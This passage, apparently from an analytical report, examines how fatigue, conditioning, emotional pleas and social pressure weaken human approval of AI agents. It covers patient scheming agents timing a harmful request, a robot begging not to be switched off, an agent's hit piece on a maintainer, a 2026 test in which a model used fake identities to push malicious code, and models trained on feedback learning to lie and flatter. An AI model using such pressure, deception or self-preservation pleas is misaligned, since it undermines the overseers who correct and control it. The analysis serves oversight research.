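Many people had seen the rare tool, but had pressed "absent" before they could stop themselves. The task was fast, with responses in under three seconds, and each person saw only 20 tools in the rarest condition. Fleck and Mitroff don't think this kind of error explains misses by radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. It is more relevant to permission prompts, which people often answer in seconds. Some of Anthropic's testers saw fifty harmless prompts before the dangerous command, which may have trained them to approve automatically as well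 as tired them.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when researchers told people after each answer whether they were right. Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect in some sorting tasks, where people start to count milder cases as examples of the rare category. Overseers are rarely told whether each approval was right, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect on them. But they do notice when nothing goes wrong, which might work like being told they were right.

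### When checking less is rational

Evans and colleagues call the low-prevalence effect "probably adaptive" in most natural circumstances, because someone who thinks they see a flying saucer is usually mistaken. Similarly, a reviewer who relaxes after a long run of harmless requests could be reasoning well.

Suppose the reviewer begins with no idea what share $\theta$ of an agent's requests is harmful, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ harmless requests and no harmful ones, the chance that the next one is harmful is

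$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta(1-\theta)^n \, d\theta}{\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^n \, d\theta} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

After 1,000 harmless requests, this is 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose that a check takes one unit of the reviewer's time and always catches a harmful request, while approving a harmful one causes a loss equal to 500 units. Checking is worthwhile as long as the expected loss from skipping it, $500/(n+2)$, is greater than 1, which holds until the reviewer has seen 498 harmless requests. By the 1,001st request, the expected loss is only about half a unit, so even a rested reviewer who knew the history would skip the check.

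The same record doesn't justify skipping every check. If the next request could wipe a customer database, a loss of 100,000 units, the expected loss is about 100 units and the reviewer should check. The reviewer also has to know that the earlier requests were harmless. A thousand unexamined approvals are weak evidence if the damage could have stayed hidden.

The rested-self test can distinguish sound learning from conditioning if the reviewer is compared with a fresh colleague who knows the agent's record. If the colleague checks the next request more carefully, the reviewer has probably formed a habit that the evidence doesn't fully justify. Another sign of conditioning is that the reviewer's behavior doesn't change when the facts do, as when someone clicks through a database request as quickly as the file edits before it.

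Some of the laboratory misses fail this test. Fleck and Mitroff told participants how rare the tools would be and warned them not to answer "absent" automatically. The participants did it anyway, and many knew a moment later that they had been wrong.

#### When the agent chooses the harmful request

The calculation above assumes that requests arrive at random, so that past requests show how common harmful ones are. It fails if the other party can choose when to send the harmful one.

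Suppose 99% of agents never send a harmful request. The other 1% are patient: they send only harmless requests until the reviewer stops checking, and then send a harmful one. Both kinds of agent are certain to send 1,000 harmless requests to a reviewer who keeps checking. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{patient} \mid 1{,}000 \text{ harmless}) = \frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 1} = 0.01$$

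The reviewer has learned nothing about which kind of agent this is. If the reviewer stops checking, the chance that the next request is harmful is 1%, about ten times what the urn calculation gave. The expected loss from skipping the check is 5 units, compared with 1 unit for making it. A million harmless requests would not change this, because an agent of the harmful kind sends its harmful request once the reviewer stops checking.

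Jia Tan's more than two years of useful work on XZ Utils before the backdoor fit this pattern.

One answer is for the reviewer to keep checking requests at random, however good the agent's record is. If an agent gains $G$ from an undetected harmful request and loses $P$ if the reviewer catches it, the agent loses on average by trying once the reviewer checks more than a share $G/(G+P)$ of requests. If the loss is nine times the gain, checking slightly more than one request in ten is enough. This works only on an agent that weighs gains against losses and can't predict which requests the reviewer will check.

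A track record can also mislead a reviewer when the agent isn't scheming. An agent that has edited a thousand files harmlessly may behave quite differently the first time it has access to a bank account. Whether or not the agent is scheming, relying on the track record is an error of reasoning that even an alert reviewer could make. Conditioning is a further problem because it can lead even a reviewer who understands all this to click "approve".

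### Irregular rewards

Behaviour that is rewarded only some of the time can be surprisingly persistent. The classic work, *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957) by the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner, describes how pigeons pecked at a key when food was delivered under different rules. The food could come after a set number of pecks (fixed-ratio) or an unpredictable number (variable-ratio). It could also come for the first peck after a set time (fixed-interval) or a varying time (variable-interval). Variable-ratio schedules, which resemble the payouts of a slot machine, produce fast and steady responding.

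When the food stops, the behaviour gradually fades, which psychologists call extinction. Extinction usually takes longer after irregular rewards than after a reward every time. One explanation is that the change is harder to notice. If every peck has brought food, a single failure shows that something is different. If each peck has had a 5% chance of bringing food, 20 pecks in a row will all fail 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). A run of failures has to reach 59 before it would be less than 5% likely under the old rule. Some persistence that people call irrational may therefore be a reasonable response to weak evidence.

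Intermittent reinforcement may apply more to an overseer's checking than to their approvals. Approving a request is rewarded almost every time because the work moves on, while checking is rewarded only when the reviewer happens to catch something. That irregular reward could help oversight by keeping people checking through long gaps between faults, which is one argument for planting known faults in the work. But if reviewers find faults too rarely, they will probably eventually stop checking.

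Overseers can also create irregular rewards for whoever is asking. A reviewer who refuses 49 requests and approves the fiftieth has rewarded persistence on an unpredictable schedule. A person might well learn to keep asking. An AI agent would learn to do so only if the approval affects its training or it remembers the result.

More worryingly, an AI system's occasional warmth or praise could make an overseer reluctant to restrict it. No known study has tested intermittent reinforcement on people acting as overseers, so applying findings from pigeons, or even gamblers, to them is an extrapolation.

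### Attachment to AI systems

The nearest evidence comes from apps that offer conversation with an AI friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had a language model play the user, and collected 200 replies from each app after a short chat. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies were attempts to keep the user there, for example by suggesting that it was too early to leave or that the companion would suffer. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellbeing app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none.

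The researchers then tested these replies on 1,161 adults who had chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. A needy plea kept them for 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, while enjoyment and guilt did not. Three-quarters of the people who wrote back after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving.

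People also resented the hint least. In a separate experiment in which people read these replies, the hint made them no more likely than a neutral goodbye to say they would quit the app, while the needy plea made them much more likely to.

None of this shows intermittent reinforcement. The hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it did not need a long history of rewards. De Freitas and colleagues also distinguish these tactics from "reward loops". And delaying a goodbye is very different from deciding not to shut a system down.

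Experiments with repeated use are closer to conditioning. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomised studies that varied how strongly an AI system sought a relationship with the user. With repeated exposure, people were more likely to say goodbye to the AI when it was more relationship-seeking, which the researchers interpret as a sign of attachment. A single session had no such effect. People responded most strongly to moderately relationship-seeking systems.

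People who used the AI repeatedly also expressed more interest in AI companionship afterwards than people who had a single session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or several, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The reported comparisons also do not vary how predictable the AI's warmth was, so they do not test intermittent reinforcement.

#### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

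In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Many users protested, often under the hashtag #keep4o, and some described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash was severe enough that OpenAI temporarily restored the model for paying users. The paper cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety concern.

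Some of the grief was plainly real. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning". But attachment was only part of the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of a relationship with the model in 27% of the 1,482 posts it analysed. Other users had lost a tool they had built their work around, or objected to losing the choice without notice. In a much larger set of posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 10% as concerning users' rights and the governance of AI. People have good reasons to complain when a company suddenly removes something they pay for. Posts from a protest movement also don't represent users in general.

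OpenAI made the decision about GPT-4o, not the users who were attached to it. Their attachment reached the company as complaints from paying customers, which even a calm and rested executive would take into account. State-based influence on users can therefore become reason-based influence on the developer, and a test of the executives' condition would not detect it. There is no evidence that GPT-4o was trying to protect itself, or that irregular rewards created the attachment. The reprieve was temporary, as OpenAI later announced that it would end developers' access to the model in February 2026.

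## Emotional provocation and social pressure

Emotional provocation is an attempt by someone seeking approval to arouse anger, guilt, fear, shame or pity in the overseer, so that the feeling drives the decision instead of the merits. Social pressure makes refusal uncomfortable by turning it into a disagreement with other people, such as a group of users who all seem to want the same change.

These feelings push reviewers in different directions, and not always towards approval. Angry people blame more readily, so an insulted reviewer may reject a good request out of spite. After a refusal, guilt can make a reviewer feel that they owe the other party something. Fear draws attention to one danger and away from others, and shame makes people want to escape public attention quickly. Pity can make whoever is pleading seem more important than people who aren't there to plead. In each case, the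 reviewer has learned nothing about whether the request is safe.

### Feelings that have nothing to do with the decision

Psychologists call an emotion incidental when something unrelated to the decision caused it, as when a reviewer is still angry about a parking ticket. Incidental emotions are useful in experiments because they carry no evidence about the decision, so any effect they have on it must be state-based.

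In *Sober Second Thought* (1998), Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock used film clips to make some people angry, then asked them to judge unrelated cases of negligence. Angrier people wanted harsher punishments. This link was weaker among people who expected to explain their judgements to someone afterwards, even though they were just as angry.

Other well-known findings about incidental emotion have not held up. In 1983, Schwarz and Clore reported that people were more satisfied with their lives when researchers phoned them on sunny days. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine larger tests of whether mood affects such judgements. Most showed no significant effect, and the rest showed much smaller effects than the earlier research. In another small study, people judged moral wrongs more harshly after a bitter drink, supposedly because it disgusted them. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated the study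 in 11 laboratories with over 1,000 people and found no such effect.

So a passing mood probably matters little to most decisions. Strong feelings about the request itself may matter more, but they are harder to study because whatever provokes them usually also conveys information.

### Disagreeing with a group

The evidence on conformity is much stronger. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others in the room secretly worked for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer aloud. Participants went along with the group on about a third of those occasions, and about three-quarters of them did so at least once. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake.

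Bond and Smith (1996) reviewed 133 studies of this kind from 17 countries and found that the effect was real but had weakened in the United States since the 1950s. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%, close to Asch's. Paying people for correct answers lowered it to 25%.

People conform partly because disagreeing is uncomfortable and partly because other people's answers are usually good evidence. Some of Asch's participants said afterwards that they had begun to doubt their own eyes, while others had known the group was wrong but didn't want to stand out. When Asch let people write their answers down privately, they conformed much less, which suggests that the discomfort of disagreeing aloud caused a large part of the effect. A single ally who gave the right answer cut errors by about three-quarters.

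A software maintainer is in a better position than Asch's participants to resist social pressure, because they can take days to answer, in writing, without facing anybody. But the complaints are public and may be about the maintainer personally, whereas Asch's participants were only judging the lengths of lines.

### The robot that asked to stay on

The experiment closest to a shutdown decision used a small humanoid robot called Nao. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, told participants they were helping to test a new algorithm. Each person spent about ten minutes with the robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot's replies.

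The researchers randomly varied whether the robot was sociable, making jokes and talking about its birthday, or polite but machinelike. At the end, a voice over a loudspeaker told everyone they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, also chosen at random, the robot then begged them not to and said it was scared of the dark.

| | Left the robot on | Switched it off, or tried to |
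|---|---|---|
| Robot objected | 13 of 43 (30%) | 30 of 43 (70%) |
| Robot said nothing | 1 of 42 (2%) | 41 of 42 (98%) |

The 28-percentage-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 85 people the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 42 points. Whether the robot had been sociable made no significant difference to the decision.

People who did switch the robot off also took longer when it objected, waiting 10 seconds on average compared with 4.7 seconds when it was silent. They waited longest, 14.4 seconds, when the robot had been machinelike before it objected. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the sociable robot to have the larger effect. They suggest that the machinelike robot's sudden emotional outburst confused people, who needed time to make sense of it. The objection had no measurable effect on waiting time among people who already disliked robots.

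All 14 people who left the robot on explained why, and some gave several reasons. Eight felt sorry for it, six did not want to act against its will, and three said they had been free to choose. Two wondered whether it would keep interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the robot's objection.

These answers make it hard to call the result purely state-based. If a robot has a will, its objection is a reason to leave it on, and a calm person might still think so later. But an experimenter triggered the robot's scripted plea, so the plea was no evidence of what the robot felt. The participants didn't know this, so the experiment mixes the effect of pity with the effect of a false belief.

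The participants also had no particular reason to switch the robot off, since leaving it on had no downside for them and put nobody at risk. They disagreed about whether the announcement was a request or a free choice. Nearly all of them were students, and they knew that cameras were recording them. An operator who has been told to shut down a malfunctioning system might be much harder to sway. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people had to give a robot what looked like increasingly strong electric shocks. Many felt sorry for it, but all of them followed their instructions up to the maximum voltage.

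The finding that a robot's plea can stop some people from switching it off rests on 13 people in one laboratory and has no known direct replication. In the most similar study, by Bartneck and colleagues in 2007, participants took three times as long to switch off a robot that had been agreeable and intelligent in a game, but that robot did not object to being switched off.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

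Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed the submission.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts, Shambaugh gives two reasons. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, because volunteers have limited time to review them. The maintainers had also set this task aside to help beginners learn, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken to make the change.

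According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. In the passage 404 Media quoted, the agent wrote that nothing was wrong with its code and that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". It also accused him of "gatekeeping".

The post argued that maintainers should judge code on its merits regardless of who wrote it. Maintainers can consider that argument, and Shambaugh answered it. An attack on the reviewer's character adds nothing to the argument, but it can make him ashamed or angry. It also gives him more to lose by refusing, because future employers might read it. Anthropic (2026) describes the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. That seems a fair description of its likely effect, although the damage to his reputation came after he refused,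 which makes it more like a punishment than a threat.

The attack did not get the code accepted. The maintainers later concluded that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth having. The agent published an apology but left the original post online.

Shambaugh thinks the post worked better on bystanders. By his informal count, about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. He attributes this partly to the post being "emotionally compelling". But people who read only the agent's blog also knew less than people who had read Shambaugh's side or the full discussion. They may have sided with the agent because they were misinformed rather than upset, and we can't tell which from a count of comments.

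#### What the operator did

The person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. They had set up the agent with OpenClaw, software for running AI agents with little supervision, and switched between models from several companies. They told Shambaugh that they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared.

The operator had, however, given the agent a personality file that called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right. The operator said they did not know when that instruction was added to the file, which the agent could edit. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to reply without asking them. After the attack, the operator told it only to act more professionally and kept it running for another six days.

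Nobody has been able to verify this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His evidence for the first includes the speed of the agent's research and the timing of the attack and apology, which both came within one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity.

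By the operator's own account, two people had some power to stop the agent. Shambaugh could refuse its code but could not stop it from writing about him. The operator could have stopped it at any time but had told it not to ask.

### The invented identities in a UK test

In July 2026 an AI agent put pressure on another maintainer, this time to approve malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts at one challenge by seven models. In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

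In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent also told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair."

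The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

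The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. But Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where the instructions were correct. Nobody had told it either to deceive people or not to.

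#### Deception and pressure in the same messages

The false identities could have influenced the maintainer in two ways. Suppose that one change in ten from strangers is malicious, and that a genuine user is twice as likely to support a good change as a malicious one. (These numbers are invented.) The odds that a change is good start at 9 to 1. Support from five independent users would raise them to

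$$9 \times 2^5 = 288 \text{ to } 1$$

so the chance that the change is malicious would fall from 10% to about 0.3%. If the submitter controls all five accounts, their support is worth nothing and the chance is still at least 10%.

Suppose five fake accounts press a software maintainer to approve a change. If the maintainer approves it because they believe the users are real, they have been deceived, and checking who the users are would prevent this. The maintainer might instead suspect the accounts and think the change should wait, but approve it because they can't face another argument with five people. This kind of social pressure could work even if all five users were genuine.

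The remark about the unfair warning looks more like pressure, because it gives no information about the code and could have made the maintainer feel guilty for having been suspicious. It could also have misled the maintainer about the sender's intentions.

Because of the refusal, the case is not evidence that either method works, but it does show that an AI agent can try both without being told to. People had already pressured the maintainer of XZ Utils through accounts that were probably fake.

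#### The October replays

AISI then checked whether the agent would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation without internet access.

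It continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After about four additions, it usually acknowledged when asked directly that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. In a further test, the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran them with eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the other six. Anthropic's newer models did so in at most 1% of runs. These newer models suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers can't tell whether the models had improved or had recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned that the results it was seeing were fabricated, which makes its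 behaviour hard to interpret too.

No human maintainer took part in these replays, so they don't show how a person would respond to such pressure or how often it would work. But the models' behavior does suggest that a maintainer can't rely on stopping an agent by explaining that they are a real person who could get hurt.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and that its usual safeguards were off. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic made the model and AISI designed the test, so each had some interest in how people saw the incident. But Anthropic did not excuse the model's behaviour, and AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled it. Whether the agent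 understood the pressure as a strategy is a separate question.

### When the distress might be real

An AI system that pleads to stay on might really be suffering, in which case its plea is evidence of that. An overseer who learned to ignore every plea would also ignore the genuine ones.

The plea alone is weak evidence that a system can suffer, however. Horstmann's robot was following a script, and its plea still moved nearly a third of the people who heard it. A language model learns from text by people, who often beg for their lives in stories, so it might produce similar words whether or not it feels anything. If someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a system can suffer, and that a plea is 1.2 times as likely if it can, hearing the plea should raise that chance to only about 6%. A person could reasonably choose other numbers, but the choice should not depend on how upsetting the plea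 is to hear.

Someone other than the overseer can examine the system's claim more carefully. They can check whether the developer trained the system to plead, whether it still pleads after learning that the shutdown is temporary, and whether it shows signs of distress when it has nothing to gain from them. The overseer has none of this information in the few seconds before pressing a button. By passing the claim on, the overseer avoids both ignoring it and letting pity decide the matter.

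This reply has weaknesses. The examiner may feel the same pity, or may work for a company that would lose money if it concluded that its product suffers. There is also no agreed test for suffering in an AI system, so an examination might be inconclusive. If the examiner has no duty to reply and no power to change anything, passing the claim on would amount to ignoring it.

The overseer can wait for the examination if the shutdown would delete the system permanently and nobody is in danger. If the system is attacking a hospital, the overseer should switch it off first, because even real distress would have to be weighed against the patients' lives. An ordinary shutdown usually doesn't delete the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and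 to interview models before retiring them.

The AISI incident is an example of stopping first and examining later. The institute ended the runs within an hour, without waiting to find out what the agent had believed about its targets. By October, its researchers had restarted the agent from a summary of its work and questioned it about those beliefs.

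## Whether AI systems would exert such pressure, by intent or as a by-product

In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code although nobody had told it to. One agent's conduct with its usual safeguards switched off doesn't show what AI systems in general would do to their overseers. The argument for expecting such pressure has five premises:

1. An overseer's decisions depend partly on the overseer's condition.
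2. What an AI system does affects that condition.
3. Training, or a developer's choice between versions, rewards approval.
4. Training can therefore reinforce conduct that weakens scrutiny, even if nobody intends it.
5. Some approvals are the last protection against irreversible harm on a large scale.

Premises 3 and 4 matter only if training causes the pressure. Neither has to be true for an agent to wear people out simply by producing a lot of work.

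### Tired people and busy agents

The evidence for premise 1 is strong for lost sleep and long, monotonous watches, but weak for a normal day of varied decisions.

The evidence for premise 2 is good on workload. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on people's files, and found that problems with the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions went through without a prompt, often because users preferred the risk to answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Since these are all reports of trouble, they don't show how often review fails.

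Asking people to check more can even reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a computer model of a reviewer who tires, not with real reviewers. Suppose, for example, that 10 of an agent's 200 actions are bad. If a filter sends the reviewer only the 20 riskiest actions, including 9 of the bad ones, the reviewer might catch 80% of those 9, or about 7. If the reviewer has to check all 200, exhaustion might reduce the catch to 20% of the 10 bad actions, or 2.

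There is less evidence about other kinds of conduct. A robot's plea stopped some people from switching it off, but no known study has tested whether a working agent's tone or timing changes how carefully professional reviewers check its requests.

### Accident, selection and strategy

An agent can tire its overseer by accident, because its task has many steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce work faster than people can review it, a problem that grows with every additional agent. This can go unnoticed long before a serious failure gets through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which agents checked in with users more often as tasks became more complex. That is sensible, but it means agents interrupt users most during the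 hardest tasks. Experienced users in the same data approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped supervising.

Training favours whatever behaviour overseers approve, including behaviour they approve because it suits them when they are tired. This selection can happen without the developer or the system being aware of it. To exert pressure as a strategy, the system would have to keep track of the overseer's condition and act in order to worsen or exploit it.

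These origins should leave different traces:

| What to look at | Accident | Selection | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and timing of requests | Follow the steps of the task | Shift over rounds of training towards whatever got approved | Change with signs that the overseer is tired |
| The same system trained without human approvals | Puts on as much pressure | Puts on less pressure | May still put on pressure |
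| A fresh overseer takes over | Nothing changes | Little changes, unless training taught the system to react to cues | The system holds back its riskiest request |

The evidence is by far the strongest for accidental pressure, since agents already produce more than many people can check. Pressure that training has selected for is harder to tell apart from deliberate strategy. Training could teach a system to react to signs of tiredness, such as curt replies late at night, without the system having any plan. A system with a plan should also adjust to situations that never came up in training.

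### Whether training rewards approval

Premise 3 is true of some systems, by their developers' account. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its agent Composer partly on rewards derived from real users' responses, and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Both figures would also improve if users read less of the code. There is no sign that this happened, but the figures can't rule it out.

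In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o. The model became excessively flattering, and the company withdrew the update. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause this. According to a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with people.)

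Developers also use rewards that do not come from people. A programming agent can earn its reward by passing automated tests, and Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving towards feedback from AI systems. The less of the reward comes from people, the less their tiredness can affect it, although an AI rater trained on tired people's judgements might judge as they did.

### Whether training could favour weaker scrutiny

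Mitchell and colleagues propose a feedback loop that would make premise 4 true. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, where an alert one would question it. If the developer counts a tired overseer's approval as a success, just like an alert one's, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These give the next overseer less to question, so the next round of approvals is even weaker evidence that the work was good.

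This argument comes from a position paper, and nobody has measured the loop. One step could also work in the opposite direction, because a short, clear plan takes less effort to read and so might leave overseers less tired and better able to notice a problem.

Even a small bias in people's approvals could have a large effect on a model. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate how raters under psychological strain shift overall preferences, and the same arithmetic applies to tired raters. If tired raters make a share $f$ of the comparisons, and tiredness raises their chance of preferring a smooth answer to a careful one by $\delta$, the overall preference for the smooth answer rises by $f\delta$. For example, if $f$ is 20% and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, the overall preference rises by 3 points, such as from 50% to 53%.

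Developers usually train a second program, the reward model, to predict what raters prefer. The 3-point shift raises its score for the smooth answer, relative to the careful one, by

$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} - \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} \approx 0.12$$

Ideal training would multiply the odds of the smooth answer by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\Delta r$ is the extra reward that answer receives and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If $\Delta r$ is 0.12 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds rise about 3.3-fold. Hiring more raters doesn't help if they work under the same conditions, because averaging doesn't cancel an error they all share.

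Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of such a shift among the people who rank models' answers, and their numbers are illustrative.

#### What training has taught models to do

There is better evidence that training on people's reactions can teach a model to exploit them in other ways. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

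In another setting, the model acted as a therapist to users who were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. The researchers made some users gullible, so that they rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from cues about their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change in the manipulative models.

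In this experiment, gullibility was a lasting trait of the simulated users, not a result of tiredness, and the model relied mainly on deception and flattery. But if tiredness shows in how people write, training could presumably teach a model to target tired users too. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

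*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported a related effect in real people, who had about 3 to 10 minutes to check each answer. After the models were trained on human preferences, people's false positive rate (how often they accepted wrong answers) rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

That result now looks doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the reward model for the reading questions was never given the stories that the questions were about. The software also cut the stories so short that the model being trained usually lacked the information to answer, so it could learn little except how to sound convincing. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only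 one of the experiments and did not repeat the tests on people. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll is also an author of the study with the gullible users.

Jackson and colleagues report that Composer, a Cursor coding agent in real use, learned to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward. Nobody had intended the extra questions, which gave users more to answer. There is no evidence that they tired anyone, but a by-product of training could add to an overseer's workload in this way.

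#### Using tiredness and causing it

Training could teach a system to benefit from an overseer's tiredness much more easily than to cause it. If tired people approve confident summaries more readily, rewarding each approval is enough to favour confident summaries. But suppose an agent sends needless requests in the morning that make its overseer careless in the afternoon. Training would reinforce those requests only if it credited them with the afternoon's approval.

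Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of one or two steps. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harmful behaviour. This obstacle may shrink, since Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before the user judges the complete result. For now, the evidence for premise 4 is fairly good for flattery and deception, weak for exploiting people who are already tired, and absent for tiring them out.

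### How likely is a deliberate strategy?

In *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in conversation, models used emotional blackmail and encouraged dependency mainly in later turns, after redefining the issue and distorting the facts. This order looks planned, but models could have learned it from human arguments, which also tend to become more emotional as they go on. The conversations analysed had only four turns, which is probably too few to wear anyone down.

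Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could time its actions to avoid inspection. No known study has observed an agent doing this in response to overseer fatigue. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, but this work is not evidence that AI systems attempt such attacks on their own.

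A capable system may also have better options than exhausting people. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) cites Hackenburg and others (2025) on political persuasion, and several other studies, as evidence that language models now change people's beliefs more effectively than human persuaders with an incentive to succeed. A system that can persuade people by argument has little reason to wear them out, especially since this might annoy them into refusing.

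Sometimes an AI agent would need neither an argument nor a tired overseer to get a command approved. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted command even early in a session, so waiting for them to tire would have raised the approval rate by only about 12 percentage points.

These are good reasons to doubt that a system would choose exhaustion as a strategy. They don't apply to pressure that arises by accident or through selection, because the system doesn't choose it. Argument is also less effective when the facts are plainly against a request. It is easier to change someone's mind about a tax policy than to find a sound reason for deleting a customer database, though a system could lie instead.

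#### No stable tendency to manipulate

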